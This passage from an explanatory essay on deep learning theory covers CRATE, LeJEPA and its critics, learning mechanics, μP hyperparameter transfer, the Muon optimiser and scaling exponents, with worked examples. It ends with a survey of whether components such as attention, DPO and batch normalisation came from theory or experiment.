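maximise R(Z) − R_c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

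R_c is the rate for coding the vectors after projecting them onto the subspaces, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z. Z now holds one vector for each patch of an image.

Each layer alternates two steps. One lowers R_c, and after some approximation it closely resembles attention, the transformer operation in which each patch takes in a weighted average of the others. The other step makes the vectors sparse:

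z(new) = max(0, z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ)

D is a learned dictionary of patterns. This step takes the place of the small network that follows attention in each layer of a transformer.

The derivation recovers a known design and also produces something new. A standard transformer uses two learned matrices to compare patches and a third to compute the information passed between them. CRATE's derivation makes all three matrices the same, so the network needs fewer weights for a given width and depth.

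On ImageNet, a CRATE with about 23 million parameters classified 70.8% of test images correctly, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22 million. A CRATE more than three times as large reached only 71.3%. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* describes CRATE as deliberately simple and not meant to match heavily engineered transformers. However, the standard transformer in this comparison was also far from its best, since Hugo Touvron and colleagues had already trained one of that size to nearly 80% on ImageNet by improving the training recipe.

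Jinrui Yang and colleagues raised CRATE's best accuracy to 85.1% in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024), using a larger set of photographs and bigger models. They also changed the sparse step by enlarging the dictionary, using separate dictionaries for its two multiplications, and adding a connection that skips the step. The original derivation didn't call for these changes, which resemble features of the standard transformer.

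### Where CRATE departs from its derivation

The exact gradient of R_c contains the inverse of a large matrix, which the designers replace with the first terms of a series. In one dimension, with the constants set to 1, this changes the slope from z/(1 + z²) to z(1 − z²). At z = 0.1 both slopes are about 0.099. At z = 2 the exact slope is 0.4 and the approximate one is −6, so a step meant to shrink the vector would enlarge it. The designers then apply a softmax, which turns the similarities between patches into positive weights that add up to 1. The softmax limits the size of the step and makes it look more like ordinary attention, but it doesn't follow from the gradient.

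CRATE also combines the results of attention with a separately learned matrix, although the derivation would reuse the subspaces. Like other transformers, it rescales its vectors between steps and adds learned markers for each patch's position.

The largest departure is in training. The objective describes what a layer should do once it has the right subspaces and dictionary, but the network has to learn both by backpropagation from labelled photographs, using the usual classification loss. Training could therefore find weights that classify well without compressing anything. A longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) argues that researchers can check for this by measuring whether each layer improves the objective, whereas they can usually judge a standard network only by its final output.

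The group also cites CRATE's attention maps as evidence. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023), Yu and colleagues trained CRATE only to classify photographs, yet its attention maps traced the outlines of objects. Those of a standard transformer trained the same way did so much less clearly. This is some evidence that the architecture encourages orderly representations. But standard transformers also trace objects when they learn without labels, as *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) shows with video, so the pattern doesn't require an architecture derived from compression.

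The group's textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), makes much broader claims. It interprets convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers as unrolled procedures for compressing data, justifies several popular training methods theoretically, and derives a version of CRATE for text. Most of this work explains methods that already existed. The textbook uses compression to organise a wide range of techniques, but an explanation this flexible would be more convincing if it also predicted which techniques will fail.

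Buchanan and colleagues claim less about intelligence as a whole. They call their book a first attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligence, but they limit it to learning knowledge from data and storing it as memory, and leave more advanced forms of intelligence as open problems. They also consider deduction "highly complementary" to trial and error.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

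LeCun set out his approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A network that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to use capacity on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun proposed that the network predict a representation of the next frame instead, which could leave those details out. He calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for representation).

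The network can collapse, which means it gives every input the same vector. Its predictions are then perfect but useless. Engineers have found several ways to prevent this. One is to train the network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, called the teacher. Another is the stop-gradient, which blocks corrections from flowing through one side of the comparison. These methods often work, but they need careful tuning, and nobody fully understands why they succeed.

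Balestriero and LeCun wanted to replace them with a principle. Their network, LeJEPA, will be used for tasks they don't know in advance, so they ask which distribution of embeddings would be safest for any task. They assume that the embeddings' total variance is fixed and that someone will later train a simple predictor, called a probe, on the embeddings.

Suppose an embedding has two features, each with variance 1. The sampling errors in a linear probe's two coefficients then have a combined variance proportional to 1/1 + 1/1 = 2. If the features instead have variances 1.8 and 0.2, the combined variance is proportional to 1/1.8 + 1/0.2, or about 5.6. For the same total variance, an equal spread in every direction therefore reduces sampling error. For probes that average over nearby examples, Balestriero and LeCun show that the bias depends on how sharply the density of embeddings changes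 across the space. The isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction, minimizes this bias.

The argument holds only if nothing is known about the task. If the task in the example used only the first feature, the uneven embedding would have a lower error, 0.56 compared with 1.

### What LeJEPA removed and what it kept

Checking whether thousands of vectors follow a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions would be slow, so LeJEPA checks one direction at a time. It projects the embeddings onto random directions and compares each projection with an ordinary bell curve. If the match held in every direction, the full distribution would be Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun call the resulting penalty SIGReg. The full objective is

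loss = (1 − λ) × (prediction error) + λ × SIGReg

The prediction error measures how far the embedding of each crop of a photograph is from the average embedding of the larger crops.

With this penalty, Balestriero and LeCun could remove the teacher, the stop-gradient and the extra prediction network without causing collapse. They trained about 50 architectures from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. Training also remained stable in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Across many runs, the training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with later accuracy, so engineers can compare settings without labelled data.

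The highest accuracy the LeJEPA paper reports on the full ImageNet is 79%. The paper also claims that LeJEPA consistently outperformed I-JEPA, an earlier method, on smaller datasets. When a probe used all the labelled data, LeJEPA's average accuracy was higher than the original I-JEPA's (79.5% to 78.5%) but lower than an improved I-JEPA's (80.7%). This is still a good result, because LeJEPA's model was about half the size and trained for a third as many passes through the data.

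The theory fixes only the target distribution. The designer chooses the architecture and the crops, and the crops determine which differences between images the network learns to ignore. Accuracy rose from 53% with one large crop and three small ones to 75% with four large and six small. Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05 and 1,024 random directions as starting points, and they chose learning rates by testing. The single hyperparameter they advertise covers only the balance between the two parts of the loss, not the whole procedure.

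Even the penalty is a compromise, because the statistical guarantee concerns the direction with the worst match, while the program averages over directions. If the program used only the worst direction, each update would draw on information from that direction alone.

### World models and the wrong kind of distance

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to an agent that plans from camera images. The network predicts how the embedding of a scene will change after each action, and the agent looks for actions that bring the embedding close to that of a goal. LeWorldModel's objective has two terms and one weight to tune, compared with seven terms and six weights for the closest alternative that also learned from raw pixels. It has 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than a system built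 on a large pre-trained network.

The agent beat that rival on the harder tasks but lost in the simplest environment, two connected rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the encoder can't easily match a high-dimensional Gaussian in such a simple environment. They also had to add a layer with batch normalisation after the encoder, because the encoder's usual final layer interfered with SIGReg.

A Gaussian target creates a further problem for planning. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving every direction equal variance changes the distances between states. Suppose an object's horizontal position usually has variance 4 and its vertical position has variance 1. One plan would leave the object 3 units too far to the right, and another would leave it 2 units too high. The second plan is better, with a squared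 error of 4 compared with 9. After both directions are rescaled to variance 1, the first plan's squared error falls to 2.25 while the second's stays at 4, so the agent chooses the first.

Kang and colleagues proved that the loss from bad plans can remain even as prediction error approaches zero, and they saw the same thing in a small simulation. They then let training adjust the target's variance in each direction, within a limit the designer sets. This raised the success rate in all four environments, although letting the variances differ more did not always help.

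### Is the Gaussian the right target?

Other researchers have kept the Gaussian and changed how the network reaches it. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) found in *VISReg* that SIGReg's corrections weaken as the embeddings collapse, which is when they matter most. If every embedding is exactly zero, the penalty is large but its gradient is zero, so it does not push them apart. Their replacement controls the embeddings' scale, shape and centre separately, with a weight for each, which makes it less simple than LeJEPA. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies the Gaussian penalty within several fixed random subspaces, and *Var-JEPA* (2026) replaces part of the fixed target with one that the network learns.

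The target also has theoretical support. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) connects LeJEPA's objective to active inference, and cites earlier findings that successful JEPAs already learn roughly Gaussian embeddings and that this helps recover the true state of the world. As with Adam, though, the objective's success can't show which principle is right.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) give the most direct test in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They built batches of 256 embeddings that filled only 32 of their 64 dimensions, then adjusted the embeddings to lower the SIGReg penalty. The test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as Gaussian. Checking more directions didn't help, because with so few images, chance variation hides the missing dimensions. Larger batches helped, but embeddings with more dimensions make the problem worse. The embeddings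 of trained LeJEPA networks were also far from evenly spread.

They also argue that the two halves of LeJEPA's loss conflict. In a Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the prediction error grows with the square of the length times the disagreement between crops, so training gives shorter vectors to ambiguous images, whose crops disagree more. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 0.2, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2. The total error is 1² × 1 + 2² × 0.2 = 1.8 if the ambiguous image gets the shorter vector, and 4.2 if it gets the longer one. Since ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, length comes to depend on direction.

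Das and Chaudhari then trained networks on 100 classes from ImageNet. SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. Penalties that enforced the derived Gaussian target more strictly, including the independence of length and direction, reached 80.0%. Dropping the independence requirement, though it is part of the target, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

Their final method, PolarReg, uses the same two step sizes in all their experiments and matched VISReg in 4.7 times fewer passes through ImageNet. It also brings back a stop-gradient, although here its purpose is to hold the target still during each update. They compared it with two older methods that use teachers, DINO and iBOT. For transformers of the same size after 400 passes, the accuracies were:

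| Method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| iBOT | 79.8% |
| DINO | 78.2% |
| PolarReg | 76.7% |
| VISReg | 75.7% |

The older methods still do better on ImageNet, but Wu and colleagues report that VISReg outperforms DINO on images unlike those in training, and also after further training on labelled data. Which method is better therefore depends on how people will use the network.

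## The case for a theory of the training process

LeJEPA and CRATE started as principles, and their designers then had to turn them into working networks. Other theorists start with networks that already work and try to explain how training produces them. They expect better methods to follow once the explanation is good enough. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued at length for this approach, which they call learning mechanics.

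Proponents of a theory of the training process point out that engineers built steam engines before physicists had thermodynamics. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) prefer a comparison with electricity. They place today's AI somewhere between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful electrical devices but had no general theory of them. Both comparisons are with technologies that eventually got a theory, so they can't show that AI will get one too.

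Poggio and Gabrieli propose two principles for such a theory. The first is that the functions worth learning are built from simple parts that each take only a few inputs. For a function of eight inputs with ten possible values each, a table of outputs needs 100 million entries. If the function is a tree of seven operations with two inputs each, seven tables of 100 entries are enough. Deep networks suit such functions because they also chain simple operations together. The second principle, which Poggio and Gabrieli describe as more conjectural, is that these functions have strong simple components, such as an overall upward trend, that gradient descent can follow. Both principles concern what networks have to learn. Simon and colleagues also want a theory of data, but most of their evidence concerns what happens during training.

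### Five lines of evidence

Researchers can record every weight and gradient at every step of training. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, so they look for laws about averages and totals, as physicists do for a gas. They offer five reasons to think such laws exist.

First, theorists can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. One such network multiplies its input by two weights in turn and has to learn weights whose product is s. If both weights start equal and very small, their product grows at first like e^(2st), where t is training time. A pattern twice as strong, meaning one with double the s, therefore takes about half as long to learn. Larger networks of this type learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

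Networks also become simpler to analyse as they approach infinite size, just as the ideal gas law comes from assuming infinitely many particles. Theorists found two kinds of infinitely wide network. In the "lazy" kind, the internal features barely change during training, and the network only learns how to combine the ones it started with. In the "rich" kind, the features adapt to the data. The kind of network depends on how the starting weights and learning rates shrink as the network widens.

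A third reason is that some measurements follow simple laws. The scaling curves that engineers fit are one example. Another is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss is unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η. The single weight in the opening section diverged when η was 1.1 because its loss had a curvature of 2, which is above the limit of 2/1.1, or about 1.8. In typical networks trained on all the data at every step, sharpness climbs to about 2/η and hovers there. Theorists can now explain much of the hovering. The weights start to oscillate, and the oscillations push them towards flatter regions. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of the climb that works for realistic networks.

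Simon and colleagues also argue that theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters. With plain stochastic gradient descent, for instance, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.

Their last evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Vision and language models also seem to represent data more similarly as they improve, although that result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

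The group admits that this is far from a finished theory. Each of its solvable networks captures only part of realistic training, and no single framework covers them all. The belief that real networks behave approximately like infinite ones is unproven. Learning mechanics also isn't meant to explain what a network's features mean, which the group leaves to interpretability research. The work on hyperparameters has had the clearest practical use so far.

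### How the learning rate should change with width

A network's width is roughly the number of units in each layer. Engineers want to tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, but the best value usually changes with width. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, specifies how it should change. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced μP in 2021, and Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that its rules can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

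The principle is that one training step should change each layer's output by an amount of order one, which neither grows nor shrinks as the network widens. Consider a hidden layer h = Wx with n inputs and n outputs, where each input x_j is of order one.

Before training, the weights are random, so the terms in each output have random signs and mostly cancel. A sum of n such terms grows like √n, so the starting weights should have a typical size proportional to 1/√n to keep the output from growing with n.

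Training updates don't cancel in this way. The gradient for the weight from input j to output i is δ_i x_j, where δ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with output i. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by η against the sign of its gradient. For the same input, the output then changes by

Δh_i = −η sign(δ_i) Σ_j |x_j|

Every term in the sum is positive, so it grows like n. To keep Δh_i of order one, η must be proportional to 1/n.

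The same reasoning covers the other layers. The first layer has a fixed number of inputs, so its learning rate can stay the same. In the last layer, training soon lines the features up with the weights, so the terms add up there too. Its starting weights must therefore shrink like 1/n, and so must its learning rate. Going from width 256 to 4,096, a factor of 16, gives these rules for Adam:

| Layer | Typical starting weight | Learning rate |
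|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Output | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.001 and every input to a hidden layer is 1 or −1. One step changes each output by 256 × 0.001, or 0.256. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by 4.096. Dividing the rate by 16 gives 0.0000625 and brings the change back to 0.256. But dividing the rate by 16 in every layer would make the input layer learn 16 times too slowly.

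The exponents depend on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the hidden layers' learning rate doesn't need to change, because δ_i already shrinks like 1/n. In every case, the derivation gives only how the learning rate should scale, and researchers still have to find a base value, such as 0.001, by experiment.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) extended μP to Adam and tested whether settings transfer from small models to large ones. Their largest experiment used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They made a small version with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. They tried random combinations of settings on the small model and copied the best ones to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

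The model with the copied settings reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. It performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across a set of benchmarks. However, the group discovered afterwards that the new run had mistakenly used a different method of tracking word positions. The μP model also used more precise arithmetic, because its training kept diverging otherwise. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with μP.

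A smaller experiment on translating German into English is a fairer comparison because both methods had the same amount of compute for tuning. The group repeated each search 25 times and scored the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly and 35.33 when they transferred settings from a model a quarter as wide. The bigger benefit was reliability, as the 25th-percentile score was 33.62 with direct tuning and 35.27 with transfer. Copying the smaller model's settings without μP made training diverge.

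Transfer has limits. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it doesn't work well for settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model. The best spread of starting weights also didn't transfer well between networks of different depths. Qiu and colleagues found that for several newer optimisers, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix, the best learning rate still changed as the network widened. For one of these optimisers, SOAP, μP's predictions failed from the start of training. Dividing the matrices into blocks of fixed size largely fixed both problems.

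Even where transfer works, the theory doesn't fully explain why. The derivation describes what happens as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". Yang, Hu and colleagues called it a puzzle. The small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate is already close to the large model's. But its loss can't be equally close, or there would be no reason to train the large model. The best learning rate must therefore converge much faster than the loss as width grows, and the derivation doesn't imply that it will. Later researchers have partly explained this by finding that a few statistics of the network settle quickly with width and appear to control the best settings.

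### Muon and the shape of an update

μP controls how much a layer's output changes by scaling the learning rate. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar control to the update itself. Its idealised form comes from the same argument that produced gradient descent in the opening section, with a different measure of how long a step is.

The measure is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. If an update ΔW has a spectral norm of at most η, no input can make the layer's output change by more than η times the input's length. Within that limit, the learner wants the update that lowers the loss fastest according to the straight-line estimate:

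minimise ⟨G, ΔW⟩ subject to ‖ΔW‖ ≤ η

G is the gradient for the weight matrix, and ⟨G, ΔW⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results.

Any matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where the columns u_i of U and v_i of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s_i. The estimate then becomes

⟨G, ΔW⟩ = Σ s_i (u_iᵀ ΔW v_i)

Since ΔW can't stretch any v_i by more than η, each bracket is at least −η. They all reach −η together when

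ΔW = −ηUVᵀ

Muon's ideal update therefore keeps the gradient's directions and discards their strengths, replacing every nonzero s_i with 1.

Suppose the gradient is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged, so its strengths are 3 and 1. UVᵀ is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which treats both directions equally. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the entries, which are all positive, so its update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and ignores the direction (1, −1) completely. With each update scaled to a maximum stretch of 1, the comparison is:

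| Update | Stretch along (1, 1) | Stretch along (1, −1) | Estimated fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Adam's first step | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The same formula can be derived from Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. Shampoo multiplies the gradient G on the left by L^(−1/4) and on the right by R^(−1/4), where L and R are running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. Without the averaging, L is US²Uᵀ and R is VS²Vᵀ. Each factor then contributes S^(−1/2), so together they cancel S and leave UVᵀ. Qiu and colleagues credit this observation to Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and say that Muon uses it. Theory therefore played some part in designing a new optimiser, whereas most of the earlier derivations only recovered Adam.

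In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a polynomial, because finding U and V exactly at every step would be slow. In the simplest version, each round replaces G with 1.5G − 0.5GGᵀG, which preserves the directions and changes each strength s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon also uses a running average of gradients, and engineers commonly use Adam for the input and output layers.

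The spectral norm also connects Muon to μP. For a hidden layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, an update with a fixed spectral norm changes each output by an amount of order one at any width. Under μP, Muon's learning rate in those layers therefore stays the same as the network grows.

### Does Muon beat a well-tuned AdamW?

Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters. This shows that Muon can work at a very large scale, but measuring how much computation Muon saved would require a matching run with AdamW.

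In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully compared optimisers on smaller models. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but Wen and colleagues suspected that many had tuned their own optimiser and not AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

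They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, adjusting one setting at a time until nothing improved. They defined speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the rival needed. The fastest optimisers all treated weights as matrices, and their advantage shrank as the models grew:

| Parameters | Best speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4 |
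| 300 million and 520 million | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon no longer improved average scores on practical benchmarks. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter would do slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW.

Qiu and colleagues disagree about the trend. They tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate with μP and the weight decay as 1/width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4× in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1×.

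Small errors in tuning can matter this much because loss falls so slowly with computation. If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, reducing it by 2% takes about 50% more computation. Wen and colleagues didn't use the faulty rule. Instead, they fitted formulas to the best settings from smaller models. But at 1.2 billion parameters they checked those formulas with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been slightly off.

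Qiu's result is the more encouraging of the two for learning mechanics, because it suggests that a theory of hyperparameters can determine whether a new optimiser looks worth using. But μP recommends a constant weight decay. The 1/width rule for weight decay came from experiments, and Qiu and colleagues say nobody knows why it works for so many optimisers. Neither group tested models close to the size of Kimi K2.

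The derivation doesn't explain why Muon beats other optimisers when it does. It proves that UVᵀ is the best single step if the loss is linear and the spectral norm is the right limit on the step, but real losses are curved and real gradients are noisy. The ideal update gives a direction with a strength of 0.001, which may be only noise, the same weight as the strongest signal. Wen and colleagues also found that several matrix-based optimisers with quite different update rules had similar speedups on small models, so Muon's exact formula can't be the whole reason for its speedup. When they trained small models on far more data, SOAP overtook Muon. They suspect that SOAP's memory of past squared gradients becomes more useful in long runs. Simon and colleagues list what makes a good optimiser among their open problems.

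### Predicting the scaling exponents

A theory of training should also explain the exponents in the scaling curves. Most attempts start from some property of the data.

One explanation of the scaling exponent starts from the dimension of the data. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional space, and a network with N parameters divides that space into about N pieces, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function within each piece, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and its squared error to the fourth power. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would mean that the data have about 11 dimensions. The theory predicts the exponent only if someone measures d independently of the scaling curve.

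Eric Michaud, one of Simon's co-authors, and his colleagues proposed another explanation in 2023. They treat the task as a long list of separate skills. They assume that the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that a network learns the most common skills first. If the number of skills it can hold is proportional to N, the skills it lacks add a loss proportional to N^(−a). If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the network learns roughly D^(1/(1+a)) skills from D tokens, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

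This theory ties the two exponents together, which allows a rough test against the Chinchilla curves. In DeepMind's original fit, which was faulty, the exponent for model size implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. The theory matches the corrected fit much worse, implying a data exponent of 0.26 when the fitted value is 0.37. It also can't be used to predict a until someone finds a way to list the skills and count how often each comes up.

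Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and others as progress towards predicting exponents. They also cite work from the same year suggesting that the exponents depend on the architecture and optimiser as well as the data. If so, measuring the data alone could not be enough to predict them. They conclude that no framework can yet predict the exponents robustly across realistic settings.

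### Are local theories enough?

Sceptics can fairly object that these results cover only parts of a system. μP covers how a few settings scale, and Muon's derivation covers a single step. Neither explains why a language model can write a program, and much of the other evidence consists of explanations for patterns that experimenters had already found.

Simon and colleagues accept that these are "local theories" but reply that they are already useful. μP, for example, reduces the compute needed for tuning without anyone having to understand the whole model. Imbue, the company where Simon works, goes further in its summary of their paper, saying that developers now use μP to train language models at production scale, but it doesn't name the developers.

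A harder objection is that engineers could get the same savings without the theory. Wen and colleagues came close with fitted formulas. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the settings they predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by searching. But they needed tuned runs at 12 combinations of model size and data for each optimiser they fitted, while μP supplies its exponents before any runs. μP can set the learning rate too high when a model grows a great deal, so Qiu and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by fitting a correction to μP when width increases more than about tenfold.

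## How much of current practice came from theory

Both sides of the argument over derivation appeal to history. Experimenters say people found today's methods by experiment, as Simon and colleagues largely concede. The other side points to methods that began with an equation. The first papers on each method help settle how much came from theory, because they usually state a motive and describe how the researchers made their choices.

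### Nine components

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained with it develop useful features in their hidden layers.

Williams also derived the basic policy gradient, in 1992. If an agent chooses action a with probability π(a) and receives reward R, then

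∇E[R] = E[R ∇ln π(a)]

The right-hand side needs only sampled actions and their rewards, so the agent can learn without knowing how its environment works. PPO, the best-known modern version, also limits how far an update can change the agent's behaviour. John Schulman and colleagues compared several such limits in 2017 and kept the one that scored best. Three years later, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that much of PPO's advantage over its predecessor came from details of the code.

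Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a more recent derivation that laboratories have used. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published it in 2023 for training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They start from a standard objective, which asks for high reward r without moving far from an original model π₀:

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is variational free energy with the sign reversed and reward in place of the log-likelihood. The best model is therefore proportional to π₀e^(r/β), so r = β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), the constant cancels, and engineers can train π directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The difference in reward is then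 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.139, which implies that people prefer A about 53% of the time. Meta used this method, DPO, for Llama 3, but added another loss term and ignored formatting tokens to keep training stable.

Residual connections came from a puzzling experiment. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2015 that a 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on its training data. The deeper network could have copied the shallower one and passed the result through its extra layers unchanged, so the problem had to be in training. The researchers made each block of layers compute a correction F(x) and output x + F(x), which makes it easy for a block to learn to pass its input through unchanged.

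Attention also came from diagnosing a problem in existing networks. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio thought that translation networks did poorly on long sentences because they compressed each sentence into a single vector. Their network could instead take a weighted average over every word. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around this operation in 2017. They justified dividing the dot products by 8 by calculating that the dot product of two random vectors with 64 entries has a standard deviation of about 8. But they chose the number of parallel attention operations by measuring translation quality.

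Gated activations, which multiply two transformed copies of a layer's input, had hardly any theory behind them. Noam Shazeer tried several kinds in transformers in 2020 and found they worked better than the usual design. He offered no explanation and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

| Component | Stated motive | How researchers chose it | Later explanation that has held up |
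|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Train hidden units | Derived it from the chain rule | It gives the exact gradient, but why descent finds good networks is only partly understood |
| Policy gradients | Learn from reward alone | Derived the gradient, then added limits by experiment | The formula is exact, but much of PPO's advantage came from coding details |
| Attention | Avoid squeezing a sentence into one vector | Diagnosed a problem, then compared translation scores | The original one, and transformers also train in parallel |
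| Adam | Handle noisy or sparse gradients | Combined existing optimisers and tested the result | Rescaling helps when weights have very different gradients, but the full reason is disputed |
| Residual connections | Make deeper networks trainable | Reasoned from a failed experiment, then tested | The direct path keeps gradients informative |
| Normalisation | Stabilise each layer's inputs | Simplified an ideal procedure and measured training speed | A smoother loss is a leading explanation, but not the only one |
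| Diffusion | Build a flexible model that is still easy to sample | Derived it, then changed the loss by experiment | Removing noise reveals the slope of the data's log density |
| Gated activations | Improve the transformer's feed-forward layers | Compared variants | None is established |
| DPO | Avoid a reward model and reinforcement learning | Derived it from an existing objective | The derivation is valid under its assumptions, but some users add terms |

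The second and third columns describe how a method originated, and the last describes what people learned about it afterwards. Combining them would overcount theory's contribution in some cases and undercount it in others. Theorists have derived Adam from Bayesian inference and from mechanics since it was invented, but neither derivation helped anyone invent it. A mistaken theory can also lead to a good method, and theory is still part of that method's history even though the explanation failed.

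### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

Batch normalisation began with a theory, although a doubtful one. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) argued that deep networks train slowly because each update to the early layers changes the inputs of the later ones, an effect they called internal covariate shift. Their ideal remedy would keep the distribution of every layer's inputs fixed by giving the inputs zero mean and unit variance and removing the correlations between them.

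Doing this in full took too much computation, so Ioffe and Szegedy treated each unit separately and estimated its mean and variance from the current batch of examples. If a unit's values on four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then learns a new scale and offset for each unit, so it can undo the normalisation if that helps. An image classifier with this normalisation matched the original's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

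In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation by putting the instability back. They added random noise after each normalisation layer and changed the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in an unnormalised network, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the unnormalised one. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

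They also defined covariate shift more broadly, as how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update, and found that batch normalisation often increased it. A 25-layer network with only linear operations had almost no shift without normalisation. With it, the gradients before and after an update were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalisation instead makes the loss smoother, so that a gradient stays accurate over a longer step. They proved this under certain conditions and measured gradients that were up to nearly 100 times more predictable. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the speed to training the length and direction of the weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes later work on residual networks, in which normalisation biases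 signals towards the shorter paths early in training. These explanations may all be partly right, but the noise experiment is strong evidence against the original one.

Transformers usually normalise across the units of a layer instead of across a batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that the outputs of the normalisation layers, plotted against their inputs, often form an S-shaped curve. They replaced the layers with such a curve, tanh(αx), which requires no means or variances, and the transformers did as well or better. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a search for better curves found one, Derf, that consistently beat standard layer normalisation. An observation about trained networks suggested the simpler design, and experiment then improved it.

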